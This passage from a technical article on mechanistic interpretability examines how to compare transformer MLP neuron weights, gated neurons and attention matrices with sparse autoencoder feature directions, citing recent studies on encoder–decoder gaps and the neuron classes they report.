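where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the extracted signals. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, which is the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. The heartbeat filter $(1,-1)$ becomes the pattern $(1,0)$, as it should. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the term suppressor variables for channels like the second one, and notes that for linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, the conversion removes them from the pattern completely.

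We can apply the conversion to a neuron's input weights. If the stream is a sum of features $f_j$ whose strengths vary independently with variances $v_j$, then

$$\Sigma_x w_{\text{in}}=\sum_j v_j\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot f_j)\,f_j$$

The pattern is a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how strongly the neuron responds to that feature and how much the feature varies. In the earlier two-feature example, with no noise and both variances equal to 1, the selective unit $(0.8,-0.6)$ has the pattern $(0.8,0)$, exactly along $d_1$. The unit with weights $d_1$ has the pattern $(1.36,0.48)$, which has a cosine of 0.94 with $d_1$ and 0.83 with $d_2$. Conversion therefore correctly ranks the selective unit as better aligned with $d_1$, and it reveals the other unit's response to feature 2, which was not apparent from that unit's raw cosine of 1 with $d_1$.

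A filter and its pattern point the same way when the data vary equally in every direction, but transformer activations don't vary this way. The full theorem doesn't apply to SAEs, because it assumes there are no more signals than channels and doesn't allow for a ReLU. But the single-filter version holds for any linear readout, including a neuron's input before its nonlinearity.

### The four pairings

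A neuron has input and output weights, and a feature has encoder and decoder directions, so there are four cosines to choose from. The same choice applies to attention heads, which have matrices in place of the neuron's vectors.

| Unit's weights | Feature's direction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Decoder | Does the feature's presence drive the unit? |
| Input | Encoder | Do the unit and the feature detect the same thing? |
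| Output | Encoder | Does the unit's output switch the feature on? |
| Output | Decoder | Do the unit and the feature write the same thing? |

Pairing a unit's input weights with a feature's decoder, or its output weights with the feature's encoder, compares a vector that writes to the residual stream with one that reads from it. When the feature's strength rises by 1, the unit's input changes by $w_{\text{in}}\cdot d$, and when the unit's activation rises by 1, the feature's input changes by $w_{\text{out}}\cdot e$. The other two pairings compare two vectors that read from the stream (input weights and encoder) or two that write to it (output weights and decoder), so they help show whether the unit and the feature are alike.

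A feature can affect a neuron's input, or a neuron can affect a feature's activation, only if the one writing to the residual stream comes earlier in the model than the one reading from it. Neither is possible with a transcoder of the neuron's own MLP, because the neuron and the encoder both read the stream before the MLP writes to it. The comparisons left are input weights with the encoder and output weights with the decoder, and a feature that corresponds to a single neuron has to match that neuron on both.

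The two output pairings can give very different results. In the example, a unit that writes along $d_2$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $d_1$ but doesn't change feature 1's input, since $e_1\cdot d_2=0$. A unit that writes along $(0.8,-0.6)$ has a cosine of 1 with $e_1$ and raises feature 1's input by 1.25, the most any vector of that length can, but it also lowers feature 2's input by 0.75. To raise feature 1 and nothing else, a unit has to write along $d_1$, whose cosine with $e_1$ is only 0.8.

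*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) shows how much the choice matters in real models, using token vectors instead of a neuron's weights. A model first writes a vector for each input token to the stream, and at the end it reads the stream with a vector for each possible output token. Comparing a feature's encoder with the input vectors indicates which tokens activate the feature, and comparing its decoder with the output vectors indicates which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng measured the share of features for which each comparison picked out a small group of closely related tokens. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share for the encoder was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The share for the decoder was near zero at the start and passed 50% in the last layer. Someone who used only decoders would have concluded that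 the early features had little to do with particular tokens.

Liu and Deng also tested the decoder comparison by intervention. On text that activated a feature strongly, they removed the feature and measured the change in the model's score for the token its decoder most promoted. They then did the same with a comparison feature that was active at the same position and had an equally long decoder vector, but had failed the token test. Across 16 sets of trials, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the token-related features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Some difference was almost guaranteed, since they had picked the token-related features for their direct connection to tokens, but the result shows that later layers don't cancel the effect. They note that this experiment can't test claims about the encoder, because removing a feature deletes its output but doesn't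 change what activates it.

A match with the decoder direction alone does not show when a feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAE features, describes features whose decoder directions are close to their targets but which almost never activate, because the SAE keeps only its $K$ largest activations and those of other features are usually larger. Across the two SAEs in the audit, the cosine between a decoder direction and its target correlated at 0.66 with how specific the effect of removing the feature was. This correlation is useful, but removing a feature with a well-aligned decoder direction still often had the wrong effect or none.

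Comparing output weights with decoder directions has a similar weakness. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that when two SAE features at different layers have similar decoder directions, this doesn't show that they are active on the same tokens or that one causes the other. Two earlier features can also jointly activate a later one even though each has a low cosine similarity with it. The same holds if a neuron replaces the earlier feature.

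Several features in one dictionary sometimes have nearly the same decoder direction. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found such a pair in an SAE for Pythia 160M. One feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoders have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoders have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the features were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either decoder direction to the residual stream after phrases such as "His ultimate" raised the score of the next word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. A neuron whose output weights point along one of these decoders also has a cosine of 0.74 with the other, so comparing output weights with decoders can't establish which feature's contexts the neuron shares, if either's.

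Features can also have nearly the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE in which about 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare features, 97.5% had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, but their decoder directions varied widely. A neuron aligned with that shared encoder direction would have matched thousands of features with different decoder directions.

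### How far apart the two directions are

Nanda's replication also gave an early measurement of how much a feature's encoder and decoder differ. He decomposed the activations of the 2,048 MLP neurons in a one-layer language model into 16,384 features. Excluding the rare group, the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder was 0.5, with possibly two clusters near 0.5 and 0.75. He reported a bug that left the decoder vectors at varying lengths and might have affected his other results. The median is far below 1 but far above chance, since cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.02.

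Nanda explained the gap in terms of the two-feature example. The decoder approximates the direction that represents a feature, while the encoder is the best direction for detecting that feature amid interference. If an encoder removed all interference from other features and otherwise stayed as close to the decoder as possible, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that 75% of the decoder's squared length lay in directions that other features also use. In practice, encoders also adapt to noise, the sparsity penalty and their own biases, so the 75% figure only illustrates the size of the gap.

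In later SAEs, the gap between encoder and decoder directions is smaller but still considerable. Liu and Deng measured Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. On the 9B model, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.8 in most layers and fell to about 0.55 in early ones. A similar public set for Llama 3.1 8B had cosines well below Gemma's at every depth. Zhang and Wang surveyed more than 600 SAEs and found median angles between encoder and decoder of 24 to 50 degrees (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64), depending on the SAE family.

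These gaps are large enough to change which units count as matches. In an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, a neuron whose input weights pointed exactly along a typical feature's encoder would have a cosine of about 0.55 with that feature's decoder, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude it. We also can't calculate one cosine from the other. If a unit has a cosine of 0.9 with an encoder, and the encoder has a cosine of 0.8 with its decoder, the unit's cosine with the decoder could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

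Zhang and Wang explain the gap differently. Transformer activations cluster around a dominant average direction, and they argue that an encoder pointing anywhere near it would make its feature active on almost every token. In their view, sparsity therefore forces encoders to be nearly perpendicular to this average, so encoders can't reliably line up with meaning. The encoders in their survey had median angles of 88 to 93 degrees from the average activation.

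The decoders also had median angles of 90 to 94 degrees, however, so the measurement doesn't distinguish them from the encoders. Chance also produces nearly right angles, since a random direction in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M is typically within about two degrees of perpendicular to any given vector. Sparsity doesn't strictly require a right angle either, because the average activation gives an encoder a constant input that a negative bias can subtract. Interference between features remains the better explanation for the gap.

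The angles also limit how much the average activation can contribute to the cosine between a weight and a feature. The average activation is an obvious possible cause of high cosines between weights and features that have no specific relationship. A shared direction contributes the product of the two vectors' cosines with that direction. A typical feature is at 94 degrees to the average activation, which is a cosine of −0.07, so the average activation can raise or lower that feature's cosine with any weight by at most 0.07. Other shared directions could contribute more.

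### A score that leaves the angle free

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measure the relation between encoder and decoder with the dot product $e\cdot d$, not the cosine, and call it the alignment score. If a feature is present alone at strength $c$, the stream contains $c\,d$ and the encoder returns $c\,(e\cdot d)$, ignoring the bias, so a score of 1 means the encoder recovers the right strength. Multiplying the encoder by a number and dividing the decoder by the same number leaves the score unchanged.

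In public SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the scores fell into two groups, with many near 1 and a substantial share near 0. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that the features near 0 are artefacts of training. In an SAE trained on a Pythia model's MLP activations, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely each feature matched one in a separately trained, larger dictionary, but only 0.32 with how well a language model could explain the feature. The score therefore accounts for 42% of the variance in the first measure and 10% in the second, so a low score suggests that a feature may not reappear in another dictionary but is a much weaker guide to whether people can interpret it. According to a comment on Nanda's replication, Bricken and colleagues had already plotted the same dot product, which was close to 1 for frequently active features and scattered around 0 for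 the rarest.

The method that gives *Aligned Training* its title forces the score to be exactly 1 for every feature. The encoder then has the form

$$e=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}+r,\qquad r\cdot d=0$$

and training can choose the perpendicular part $r$ freely. For a decoder of length 1, the cosine between the two is $1/\lVert e\rVert$. The ideal encoder in the two-feature example, $(1,-0.75)$, has a score of 1 and a cosine of 0.8. An encoder of length 10 could also have a score of 1, with a cosine of 0.1. The constraint fixes how strongly the encoder responds to its own feature and leaves it free to lean away from others. In the experiments it reduced the share of features that never activate from about 20% to near zero in small ReLU dictionaries, and it generally improved reconstruction. Features from different training runs also became more alike. None of this makes it safe to substitute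 the encoder for the decoder in a comparison with weights.

### Does tying the directions help?

Cunningham and colleagues avoided the choice by tying the encoder and decoder, which means forcing them to be the same vector. This reduces the four pairings to two, one for a unit's input weights and one for its output weights. But a tied feature with direction $d_1$ still has a cosine of 1 with the unit that responds to both features and 0.8 with the unit that responds only to feature 1. Tying constrains only the dictionary, so the transformer's own weights can still act as filters.

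Tying the encoder and decoder directions also makes the dictionary's reconstructions less accurate. Suppose the tied directions are $d_1$ and $d_2$, there is no bias, and only feature 2 is active, at strength 1. The encoder then gives a false reading of 0.6 for feature 1, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction. Training can reduce this error by adjusting biases or moving the directions, but the moved directions no longer match what the features add. Brzozowski and Chung compared tied and untied SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Tying left fewer features permanently inactive but gave worse reconstructions. Tying does little harm when features overlap only slightly, or when overlapping features seldom occur together and a bias can remove the weak false readings.

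Tying the encoder and decoder weights makes little sense for transcoders. The encoder reads the MLP's input and the decoder predicts the MLP's output, so a tied transcoder could only represent features for which the MLP writes back the direction it reads.

Even when the encoder and decoder are untied, the decoder direction can also differ from the true feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features and varied how many features each SAE could use at once. When this number was too high or too low, the decoder directions became mixtures of several true features. Mixing was lowest when the number matched the data, and the decoder directions were then also closest to perpendicular to each other. A unit that mixes the same features as a decoder direction can therefore have a higher cosine with it than a unit that responds to only one true feature.

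## MLP neurons: input, gate and output vectors

The pairings so far assumed that each neuron reads the residual stream through one vector, as in GPT-2. In Gemma, Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models, each neuron reads through two vectors, the input and gate vectors, and its activation depends on a product of the two readings. Comparing a feature with only one of these vectors can miss a perfect match with the other.

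### The ungated neuron

An ungated neuron has the activation $a=\sigma(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x+b)$. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises $a$ fastest, is

$$\nabla_x a=\sigma'(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x+b)\;w_{\text{in}}$$

For a neuron without a gate, the gradient of the activation with respect to the residual stream is $w_{\text{in}}$ times a scalar that depends on the input. A change to the stream at right angles to $w_{\text{in}}$ doesn't affect the activation, so $w_{\text{in}}$ is the vector to compare with a feature's encoder direction.

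GPT-2's $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.17. People usually treat the dip as negligible.

### Two reading vectors and a sign

A gated neuron computes two dot products and multiplies them after passing one of them through $\sigma$:

$$a=\sigma(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\quad u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

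In Llama and Qwen, $\sigma$ is the SiLU (also called Swish), $g/(1+e^{-g})$. Gemma uses the GELU. Both functions are close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron is on, while $u$ determines the sign of its output and contributes to its size. With a SiLU, $g=4$ and $u=3$ give an activation of about 11.8. With $u=-3$ the activation is about −11.8, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream.

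If we reverse the signs of both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, the neuron's output doesn't change. The sign of a feature's cosine with $w_{\text{up}}$ can therefore be interpreted only together with the sign of $w_{\text{out}}$. We can't flip $w_{\text{gate}}$ in the same way, because $\sigma$ responds differently to positive and negative inputs.

### The effective encoder

The exact gradient of a gated neuron is

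$$\nabla_x a=\sigma'(g)\,u\,w_{\text{gate}}+\sigma(g)\,w_{\text{up}}$$

At large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ and its slope is close to 1, so

$$\nabla_x a\approx u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

The gradient's direction now depends on the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that when $g$ and $u$ have similar magnitudes, the gradient lies along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u\approx g$ and along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u\approx-g$. They call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders, one for positive activations and one for negative.

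When $a$ is negative, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$, which moves $a$ closer to zero. Inputs that drive the neuron strongly negative lie in the opposite direction, along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$. A feature that detects the neuron's negative activations should therefore have a cosine near −1 with $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$, and its decoder should point along $-w_{\text{out}}$.

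There is another way to get the same two vectors, without a gradient. When the gate is large the activation is roughly $gu$, and

$$gu=\tfrac14\Big[\big((w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2-\big((w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

The sign of the neuron's activation depends on whether more of the residual stream lies along the sum of the input and gate vectors or along their difference.

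Now suppose that $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are perpendicular and equally long, and that a feature's encoder points exactly along their sum. Its cosine with $w_{\text{up}}$ is

$$\frac{w_{\text{up}}\cdot(w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})}{\lVert w_{\text{up}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

and its cosine with $w_{\text{gate}}$ is the same. A perfect match therefore barely passes a threshold of 0.7 if we check only one reading vector. A feature with a cosine of 0.9 with the sum averages 0.64 with the two vectors and could easily fail. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the gate and up vectors are approximately perpendicular in the models they surveyed, so this is the ordinary case.

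The same geometry can also produce a false match. A feature that points exactly along $w_{\text{gate}}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the sum, but when it is present alone, $u$ is zero and the neuron doesn't activate. A cosine of 0.71 with an effective encoder could therefore come from a feature that only opens the gate. Checking the cosines with $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ separately distinguishes this case from a real match.

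The length of $w_{\text{up}}$ is as arbitrary as that of a ReLU neuron's input weights, but the longer it is, the closer the sum $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ gets to the direction of $w_{\text{up}}$. It is therefore safer to scale both vectors to length 1 before adding them. The resulting direction also gives the largest product $gu$ for an input of fixed length, whatever the lengths of the weights. If $w_{\text{up}}$ is three times as long as a perpendicular $w_{\text{gate}}$, the raw sum has a cosine of 0.89 with the sum of the normalised vectors, so the difference is modest unless the lengths are very unequal.

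### Where the approximation fails

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the effective encoders on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B. The average gradient direction roughly matched the prediction, but they kept only strong activations, so the result may not hold for weak ones.

When $g=0$, the SiLU is zero and its slope is one half, so the gradient lies entirely along $w_{\text{gate}}$. At $g=-1$, the gradient is about $0.07\,u\,w_{\text{gate}}-0.27\,w_{\text{up}}$. The coefficient of $w_{\text{up}}$ is negative, so increasing $u$ lowers the activation. The SiLU never falls below about −0.28, which limits the size of these effects, but they are not noise. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) argues that the habit of ignoring negative inputs comes from ReLU models, where it was correct. The paper finds that the negative region plays an active role in a small group of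 neurons that distinguish similar inputs and whose outputs are far from normally distributed.

The condition that $g$ and $u$ be of similar size is less strict. If the vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the gradient still has a cosine of 0.89 with the vectors' sum when $u$ is three times $g$, and 0.77 when $u$ is ten times $g$.

A bigger difficulty is that a gradient describes small changes around one input, whereas a match with an encoder direction suggests that one dot product determines the whole response. For a gated neuron it doesn't. Take three inputs for which $(w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x$ equals 4:

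- $g=2$ and $u=2$ give an activation of about 4.
- $g=4$ and $u=0$ give 0.
- $g=5$ and $u=-1$ give about −5.

A transcoder feature whose encoder pointed along the sum would respond identically to all three.

Substituting a sum of features $x=\sum_j c_jf_j$ into the product shows where this comes from:

$$a\approx\sum_j\sum_k c_j\,c_k\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot f_j)(w_{\text{up}}\cdot f_k)$$

A gated neuron's response contains a term for every pair of features. One feature may only open the gate while a second determines the sign of the response, so neither activates the neuron alone. This interaction can't be detected by taking the cosine with one feature at a time. In an ungated neuron, the contributions of two features can only add or subtract before the nonlinearity.

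### Cosines within a neuron

The effective encoders describe what a neuron reads. We can also compare this with what the neuron writes, without using a sparse code, because all the vectors come from the same neuron. The earlier remark about neurons that subtract what they read was based on this kind of comparison.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) plotted the cosine between each neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ against how often its activation was above zero. They studied two sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, all with ungated neurons. Almost all the neurons that were active most of the time had input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. The cosines also seemed to stay between about −0.8 and 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues described both findings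 as mysteries.

Part of the first finding is easy to interpret, because a ReLU-like neuron that is always on behaves almost linearly. Ignoring normalisation and the bias, it multiplies the stream's component along $w_{\text{in}}$ by $1+w_{\text{in}}\cdot w_{\text{out}}$. If that dot product is −0.3, the neuron removes 30% of the component at every token. This doesn't explain why training produces so many such neurons early in the network.

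Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compare all three vectors of a gated neuron, which gives three cosines. (Their $w_{\text{in}}$ is $w_{\text{up}}$ here.) They sort neurons into six classes by two of the cosines, treating a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ doesn't matter, because negating both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses it without changing what the neuron computes.

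| Class | Cosine of up and output | Cosine of gate and output, ignoring sign | Typical effect when the gate is open | Share in OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction it reads | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens the up direction, whichever sign it has | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Removes some of the direction it reads | 0.2% |
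| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens the up direction, whichever sign it has | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between | Above 0.5 | Adds or removes the gate direction, depending on $u$ | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction unlike either it reads | 54.6% |

The shares come from Gerstner and Schütze's counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data. The counts include what they call atypical cases, in which the third cosine, between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, differs from what the other two would suggest. For example, a neuron's two reading vectors may be perpendicular while its output vector lies halfway between them, at a cosine of 0.71 with each. Such a neuron counts as an enrichment neuron, although its three vectors are far from collinear.

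The classes are consistent with the effective encoders. Take an ideal conditional enrichment neuron, with $w_{\text{out}}$ exactly along $w_{\text{up}}$ and a perpendicular gate vector of the same length. Inputs along $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}}$ make it add $w_{\text{up}}$, and inputs along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$ make it subtract $w_{\text{up}}$. In both cases its output has a cosine of 0.71 with the input that drives it most. For an ideal proportional change neuron, where $w_{\text{out}}$ lies along $w_{\text{gate}}$, the cosine is 0.71 for positive activations and −0.71 for negative ones. A proportional change neuron can therefore strengthen a direction on one token and remove it on the next, which is a good reason to match positive and negative activations to separate features.

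### From enrichment to depletion

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, the median cosine between $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative by the end of the network. The positive medians were mostly due to conditional enrichment neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, and over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share outside the orthogonal output class rose to half. The few neurons outside this class in late layers were often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models also had many conditional depletion neurons in their middle-late layers.

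The shift is consistent across models and far too large to be chance, since a cosine of 0.5 between random vectors in thousands of dimensions practically never occurs. The explanation for it is less certain. Earlier work on factual recall found that models first add related information to the representation of a subject, so the representation of "Ireland" might come to include information about "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add this information in the early-middle layers, and that depletion neurons later remove what the next prediction doesn't need. They proposed to test this by ablating the neurons. The cosines alone are compatible with this explanation but don't distinguish it from other explanations about early and late layers.

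The gated models' pattern doesn't hold for all transformers, since in GPT-2 it is reversed and neurons with opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the early layers. Gating might cause the difference, but the gated models also differ from GPT-2 in size, data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of gating.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a tool for browsing neurons, reports that $\cos(w_{\text{up}}, w_{\text{out}})$ in OLMo 7B has a strong negative correlation with how often the gate is positive. As in GPT-2, neurons that are on most of the time tend to remove what they read. Gerstner and Schütze had already described this correlation in *Weakening neurons* (2025), which *GLUScope* cites as an anonymous submission.

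The approximate limit at 0.8 also carried over. In the 12 models, almost no neurons came close to the ideal cases, and the cluster of conditional enrichment neurons was well inside the geometric limit. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these neurons add something related to what they read rather than simply copying it. This is consistent with the measured cosines, since at a cosine of 0.6 most of the output vector's squared length lies outside the direction the neuron reads. But the added part could equally be an unrelated concept in superposition, and a cosine doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

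The threshold of 0.5 also doesn't mark a natural boundary. Truly orthogonal output neurons would cluster around zero on both cosines, but no such cluster appeared. Many neurons labelled "orthogonal output" belonged to clusters centred clearly above or below zero. One of the case studies, a conditional depletion neuron in OLMo, had a cosine of −0.4992 between gate and output, so it missed the depletion class by less than 0.001. Unlike the change in the median with depth, the shares in the table therefore depend on the choice of threshold.

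### Different vectors, same concept

Comparing the input, gate and output vectors within every neuron of a model takes under a minute, and errors in a feature dictionary can't affect the result. The comparison shows how the vectors relate to each other, but not which concept any of them represents.

Two vectors can be related even when their cosine is close to zero. OLMo neuron 29.4180 (layer 29, neuron 4180) promotes the word "there". Its gate and up vectors have a cosine of −0.03, but when Gerstner and Schütze compared each vector with the model's output vocabulary, both favoured words such as "here". They call this double checking. It is possible because two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.71 with the same third vector.

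Gerstner and Schütze explain that checking for the same concept with two reading vectors narrows the set of inputs that activate the neuron. A single dot product is positive on half the space, but dot products with two perpendicular vectors are both positive on only a quarter of it. Multiplying the dot products also reduces interference. Suppose an unrelated feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept's direction and no other overlap with the two reading vectors. A ReLU neuron aligned with the concept and without a bias responds to that feature at 30% of full strength. In the gated neuron, both dot products fall to 30%, and at large gate values their product falls to 9%. This only reduces interference from features that occur alone, because two features that each match one reading vector can still activate the neuron together.

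The 2025 paper and *GLUScope* describe the same behavior of neuron 31.9634, in OLMo's last layer, differently because *GLUScope* reverses the signs of $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. In the 2025 paper, the neuron's up and gate vectors have a cosine of −0.72, and Gerstner and Schütze are surprised at how often it activates positively. In *GLUScope*, the two vectors are highly similar, and the surprise is that the neuron often activates negatively. The largest positive and negative activations are 5.12 and −3.48 in the 2025 paper, and 3.48 and −5.12 in *GLUScope*.

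With the second set of signs, $w_{\text{out}}$ points towards "again", and both reading vectors point away from it. By its weights, this is a depletion neuron, with a cosine of −0.85 between its up and output vectors. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, $g$ and $u$ would have the same sign about 75% of the time, given how similar the gate and up vectors are. But on 20 million tokens of text, $g$ was positive and $u$ negative 67.7% of the time. The average transformer activation is far from zero, and its constant contribution to $g$ and $u$ might give them opposite signs, although Gerstner and Schütze didn't test this.

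Both readings were negative on 17% of tokens. The strongest activations among these were closely related to "again". A typical example is "once", where "again" is a likely next word. The gate is slightly negative there, so the SiLU returns a small negative number, and multiplying it by a negative $u$ gives a positive activation that adds "again" to the stream. The neuron therefore reinforces a direction that we would expect it to deplete from its weights, and does so on inputs that point opposite to its positive effective encoder.

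These activations reach at most 1.58, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would have missed them. They aren't negligible inputs, though. Since the SiLU can't go below −0.28, an activation of 1.58 requires $u$ to be at least 5.7 in size. A comparison that used only the effective encoders would have concluded that "again" works against the neuron's positive activations. (Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from neurons that looked interpretable, all in the last few layers, so nobody should infer from this one how common such behaviour is.)

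### One weight vector, several concepts

So far we have matched each reading vector to one direction, but if a neuron responds to several concepts, its gate vector may be a mixture of several directions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for separating these directions using only the weights.

Avrahamy and colleagues start from the model's output matrix $U$, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a weight vector $w$ by $U$ gives a score for every token. For a random direction, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a direction that represents one concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near average. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, measures how heavy the tails are. They tested this on output vectors that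 earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median such vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and than 95% in OLMo 7B.

ROTATE looks for a vector $v$, of the same length as $w$, that minimises

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

The first term rewards heavy tails, and the second keeps $v$ close to the neuron's actual weights. The method gets $v$ by reflecting $w$, which can produce any vector of the same length as $w$. After finding one such vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. Without the masking, repeated searches converge to the same channel. The researchers ran 50 rounds per weight vector.

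Together the channels reconstruct the original vector with a cosine above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the channels are meaningful, because the second term ties every channel to $w$. Fifty otherwise random vectors that each had a cosine of 0.4 with $w$ would also sum to a vector whose cosine with $w$ is 0.95. Evidence that the channels are meaningful has to come from the neuron's behaviour.

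Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two in instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each channel of the gate vector and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

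The comparison method in this experiment is the one examined in the previous sections. Avrahamy and colleagues took a public SAE of the residual stream, calculated the dot product of $w_{\text{gate}}$ with every encoder direction, and kept the features with the highest values. They produced descriptions in the same way as for ROTATE, and 34% to 49% of these features passed, depending on the layer. The SAE features that align best with a neuron's gate vector therefore give some information about when it activates, but more than half of them failed in every layer tested. These rates are averages over several features per neuron, and the single best match may do better. The test also uses the gate alone, which can't determine the sign of the activation, so some correct descriptions may have failed because the inputs they describe made the neuron fire negatively.

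A second measure was how much of a neuron's range of activations the channels explain. ROTATE scored 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the better of two SAE baselines and 0.20 for chance. Subtracting a channel from the weights also selectively disabled the matching part of the neuron's behaviour. Two simpler ways of splitting the weights, tried on Gemma, did no better than chance, so a list of extreme tokens isn't enough to produce the result. The main limitation is that ROTATE relies on the vocabulary. A direction that stands for a position in a line, or for an intermediate step that no token expresses, may not produce a heavy tail. Consistent with this, ROTATE's gains were largest in the middle and late layers.

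If a weight vector is a mixture of feature directions, its highest cosine with any one feature is limited however good the dictionary is. A vector made of $n$ perpendicular directions in equal amounts has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with each, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.32 for ten. Even if a dictionary contained all ten directions exactly, the best match would be 0.32, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that the dictionary had nothing corresponding to the neuron.

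The next few matches are therefore worth reporting too, with the share of the weight vector's squared length that they cover jointly. Ten perpendicular features, each with a cosine similarity of about 0.32 to the weight vector, cover all of it. Joint coverage rises with the number of features whether or not they mean anything, so it also needs a baseline, for example the coverage obtained by matching the same number of features to random weights with the same covariance. For a gated neuron, one would do this for $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ separately before combining them, since a feature found in only one of the two can't activate the neuron alone.

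## Attention heads: comparing matrices with features

A gated neuron reads the residual stream through two vectors. An attention head with 64 internal dimensions has query, key and value matrices with 64 rows each, and an output matrix with 64 columns. We would learn very little by treating the rows as 64 small neurons and computing each one's cosine with every feature, because we can replace the rows with different ones without changing the head's behaviour at all.

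### What a head computes

A head first decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. It multiplies the two stream vectors by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to get a query and a key, and takes their dot product:

$$(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$$

It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of internal dimensions. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, then gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$. Finally the head adds to token $i$

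$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad W_{OV}=W_OW_V$$

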